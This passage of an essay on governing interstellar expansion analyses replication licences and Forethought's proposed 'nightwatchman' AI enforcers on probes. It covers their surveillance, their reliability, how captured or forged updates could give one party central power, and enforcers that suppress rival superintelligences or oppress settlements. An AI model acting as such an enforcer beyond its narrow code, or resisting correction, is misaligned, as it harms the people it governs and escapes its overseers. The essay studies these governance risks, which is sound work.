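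Ivliev supports expansion with the inequality pV > c. Here p is the chance per billion years of a local catastrophe that would destroy a civilization with no backups elsewhere, V is the value the civilization places on surviving, and c is the cost of the backups. He argues that c is so small that almost any risk at home justifies sending backups.

But his c counts only energy. If the probes themselves have a chance q of causing a ruinous runaway over the same period, the condition becomes

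pV > c + qV.

When c is tiny, this condition is close to p > q. Replicating probes are then worthwhile only if they protect against more danger than they create, however cheap they are to launch.

Some of Ivliev's figures favour probes that don't replicate over probes that do. He counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, which a civilization could reach by launching one probe a year for 10,000 years. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to one per cent of the speed of light would take about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply in a few hours. Those first 10,000 backups would need no signing key, because none would copy itself. But they would have to last without a factory that could replace all their parts, since such a factory could also build another probe.

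Self-replication becomes much more useful for reaching the rest of the Galaxy. A cautious programme could therefore begin with probes that cannot copy themselves and put off choosing between a licence and its alternatives until its planners wanted to go further.

### An enforcer on every probe

The most detailed published alternative to control from home is the nightwatchman, an on-board monitor that Forethought proposed in August 2026. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Forethought credits the idea to a passing suggestion in *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance, and notes that others had similar ideas earlier.

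Enforcement has to be local because messages are slow. Past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, according to an observation by Kevin Kohler that Forethought cites, whereas a message to the nearest star takes more than four years. The proposal works as follows:

1. Before a probe leaves the solar system, people agree on a short universal code. It requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering.
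2. The nightwatchman on each probe enforces this code at the new star. To keep its advantage there, it ensures that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
3. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, audits how the inhabitants use computers and other resources, so that it can stop a forbidden act before it happens.
4. Any probe that leaves must carry a copy of the nightwatchman and obey rules against wasteful racing.
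5. The nightwatchmen change their policies when "legitimate authorities" send an update, for example after a universal vote.

Forethought would exempt probes that travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating technology. It warns against sending other probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late.

This scheme covers dangers that a licence does not. A settlement that never wants another probe could still torture minds or run a physics experiment that destroys its neighbours. One feared experiment would trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at light speed and destroy all particles in its path. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

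Nightwatchmen could also enforce bargains between distant settlements. Suppose two people in galaxies 2 million light-years apart each promise to use some of their resources for something the other values. If one cheats, the other may keep honouring the deal for 2 million years before finding out. A nightwatchman at each end could check and enforce the deal from the start.

This safety requires extensive surveillance. Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility at its star, and accepts that this could reduce the value of the future for people who care about privacy or self-determination. Forethought would limit enforcement to galactic-scale harms and allow looser checks on lesser matters, such as unpaid taxes.

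### How reliable would it have to be?

Forethought wants enforcement reliable enough that the expected number of failures across the whole future is well below one. Across the Galaxy's 400 billion stars, a lifetime failure rate of one in ten trillion per star would give 0.04 expected failures. If all 20 billion galaxies that Ord considers reachable had as many stars as ours, the rate would have to be 20 billion times lower to give the same result.

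Backups and error correction might make independent faults very rare, but a bug shared by every nightwatchman would appear everywhere at once. Forethought suggests using several designs that enforce the same code, while recognizing that this makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using one design leaves a 1 per cent chance that every star has a flawed nightwatchman. Using 100 designs practically eliminates that risk, but raises the chance that at least one design is flawed to 63 per cent.

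Whether one nightwatchman design or many is better depends on the danger. A single design is safer if a rogue settlement at one star could destroy all the others. If the greater danger is that nightwatchmen will oppress their own settlements, many designs are better, because a flaw in one design would leave most settlements unaffected. The nightwatchmen are meant to prevent the first disaster but could cause the second, so the founders cannot choose a number of designs that is best for both.

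### Does the nightwatchman remove central power?

A nightwatchman doesn't need a signature from the origin for each copy, so expansion doesn't have to wait for replies and can continue if the origin dies. Nobody at the origin can hold up a settlement by refusing to answer.

The updates, however, bring central power back. A nightwatchman must be able to tell a real update from a forged one, and a digital signature is the natural way to do this, although Forethought doesn't specify a method. Whoever controls that signature would have more power than the holder of a replication licence key, which governs new copies. An update could change what a nightwatchman does to people already living around a star, and they would have no means of resisting.

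Founders could avoid this by accepting no updates after launch. Forethought doubts that updates about new ways of destroying the universe will be needed, because it expects science to be far advanced before expansion begins. But without updates, the nightwatchmen would enforce the founders' code even if everybody later rejected it. The power would belong to whoever wrote the code and built the first nightwatchman, and it would become permanent when the probes left. The most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving updates anyway, because the expansion of the universe will cut them off from messages.

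The proposal therefore removes the signing office but not the power to set terms for everyone. Somebody keeps that power if updates are allowed, and otherwise the terms are fixed at launch. To apply the earlier test, suppose nightwatchmen would cut the chance of a runaway from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and the origin's death would do no harm. If a bad code or captured updates would be as harmful as a runaway, founders could tolerate up to an 18 per cent chance of either, or 9 per cent if the harm would be twice as great.

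Forethought accepts that the scheme is a lock-in event. A code that is too broad and hard to change could end moral progress, but rogue actors could evade one that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Forethought still argues that the nightwatchman may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, which is plausible if one settlement could destroy the universe. If the main danger is runaway probes, a licence limited to safety conditions locks in much less, because it leaves existing settlements alone.

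A time limit would reduce the downside. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to others. Most lives might come after that point, but the settlements would no longer have any protection against astronomical suffering.

Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It would not trust any current government with such surveillance, but it expects that provably secure AI systems with precisely limited tasks will eventually be possible. Founders cannot adopt the proposal as a safeguard until somebody can build and check such a system, which gives them a reason to wait before launching.

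### Waiting before launch

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends delay, mainly because early decisions about space could last indefinitely. He suggests banning or limiting claims to resources in space, or requiring approval from many countries. Such rules might take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. He presents these as initial ideas and expects many of his suggestions to prove misguided.

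New laws or treaties could allow travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement, or only for missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. MacAskill thinks advocates might get such a clause adopted without much resistance. But a scientific probe that can copy itself could also found settlements, so its equipment matters more than its stated purpose, and inspectors would have to check what it could build.

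Waiting loses very little if nobody else launches first. Using Ord's figure for the value of a year's delay, a thousand-year wait would lose about 0.00002 of a point in the worked example. Engineers could use that time to attack verifiers in laboratories near home, where they could repair any weakness they found.

But a delay needs an enforcer too, because one state could end it by launching early. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 forum post, proposes a single superintelligent peacekeeper that would stop premature launches, among other duties. The post compares an early claim on the stars to an imaginary treaty in 1700 that gave England the whole Galaxy beyond Earth in exchange for Canada. People today would not accept it, because the powers of 1700 did not represent them and did not know what they were giving away.

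This peacekeeper would remain at home, so people could change its duties or retire it by a procedure agreed in advance. That makes it easier to correct than a nightwatchman on a distant probe. The post suggests requiring a consensus of the major powers, but doesn't name them because today's powers may not matter in a century. This would give each major power a veto over reform, and any power that benefits from the delay could use its veto to keep the ban forever.

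### Promises with an end date

To avoid such permanence, MacAskill proposes that new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who held that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for a permanent settlement opened after five years, and the definitive agreements took effect four years later.

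A temporary ban on launching probes could work in the same way, because all the parties would still be in the solar system when it came up for renewal. A temporary rule carried by a probe could not, because a settlement 1,000 light-years away could not take part in a vote at home every 20 years. If the rule lapsed whenever no renewal message came, it would be fail-open, and if it stayed in force, it would in effect be permanent. Intelsat's members could also replace their interim terms before anything irreversible had happened, but nobody could recall probes launched under interim terms.

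Founders could instead make the first stage small and let people correct mistakes between stages. A reader replying to Forethought suggests raising people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and studying what goes wrong before anyone leaves it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* would allocate the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each later shell of the same thickness to some future competition or civic process. It notes that *AI 2040* considers something similar, distributing 10 per cent of resources at once, another 10 per cent after a century and another 10 per cent after a millennium.

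Replication licences would work well if they were issued for one shell of space at a time. The first could cover only stars within 1,000 light-years, about 0.04 per cent of the Galaxy's disc. Probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to reach the edge, and a signal would take 1,000, so the key-holders could spend 9,000 years deciding whether to open the next shell. A captor who seized the key in the meantime could not change what had already happened inside the first shell, but could dictate terms for everything beyond it. If the origin died before answering, the expansion would stop at the edge unless the settlements inside had the authority to open the next shell.
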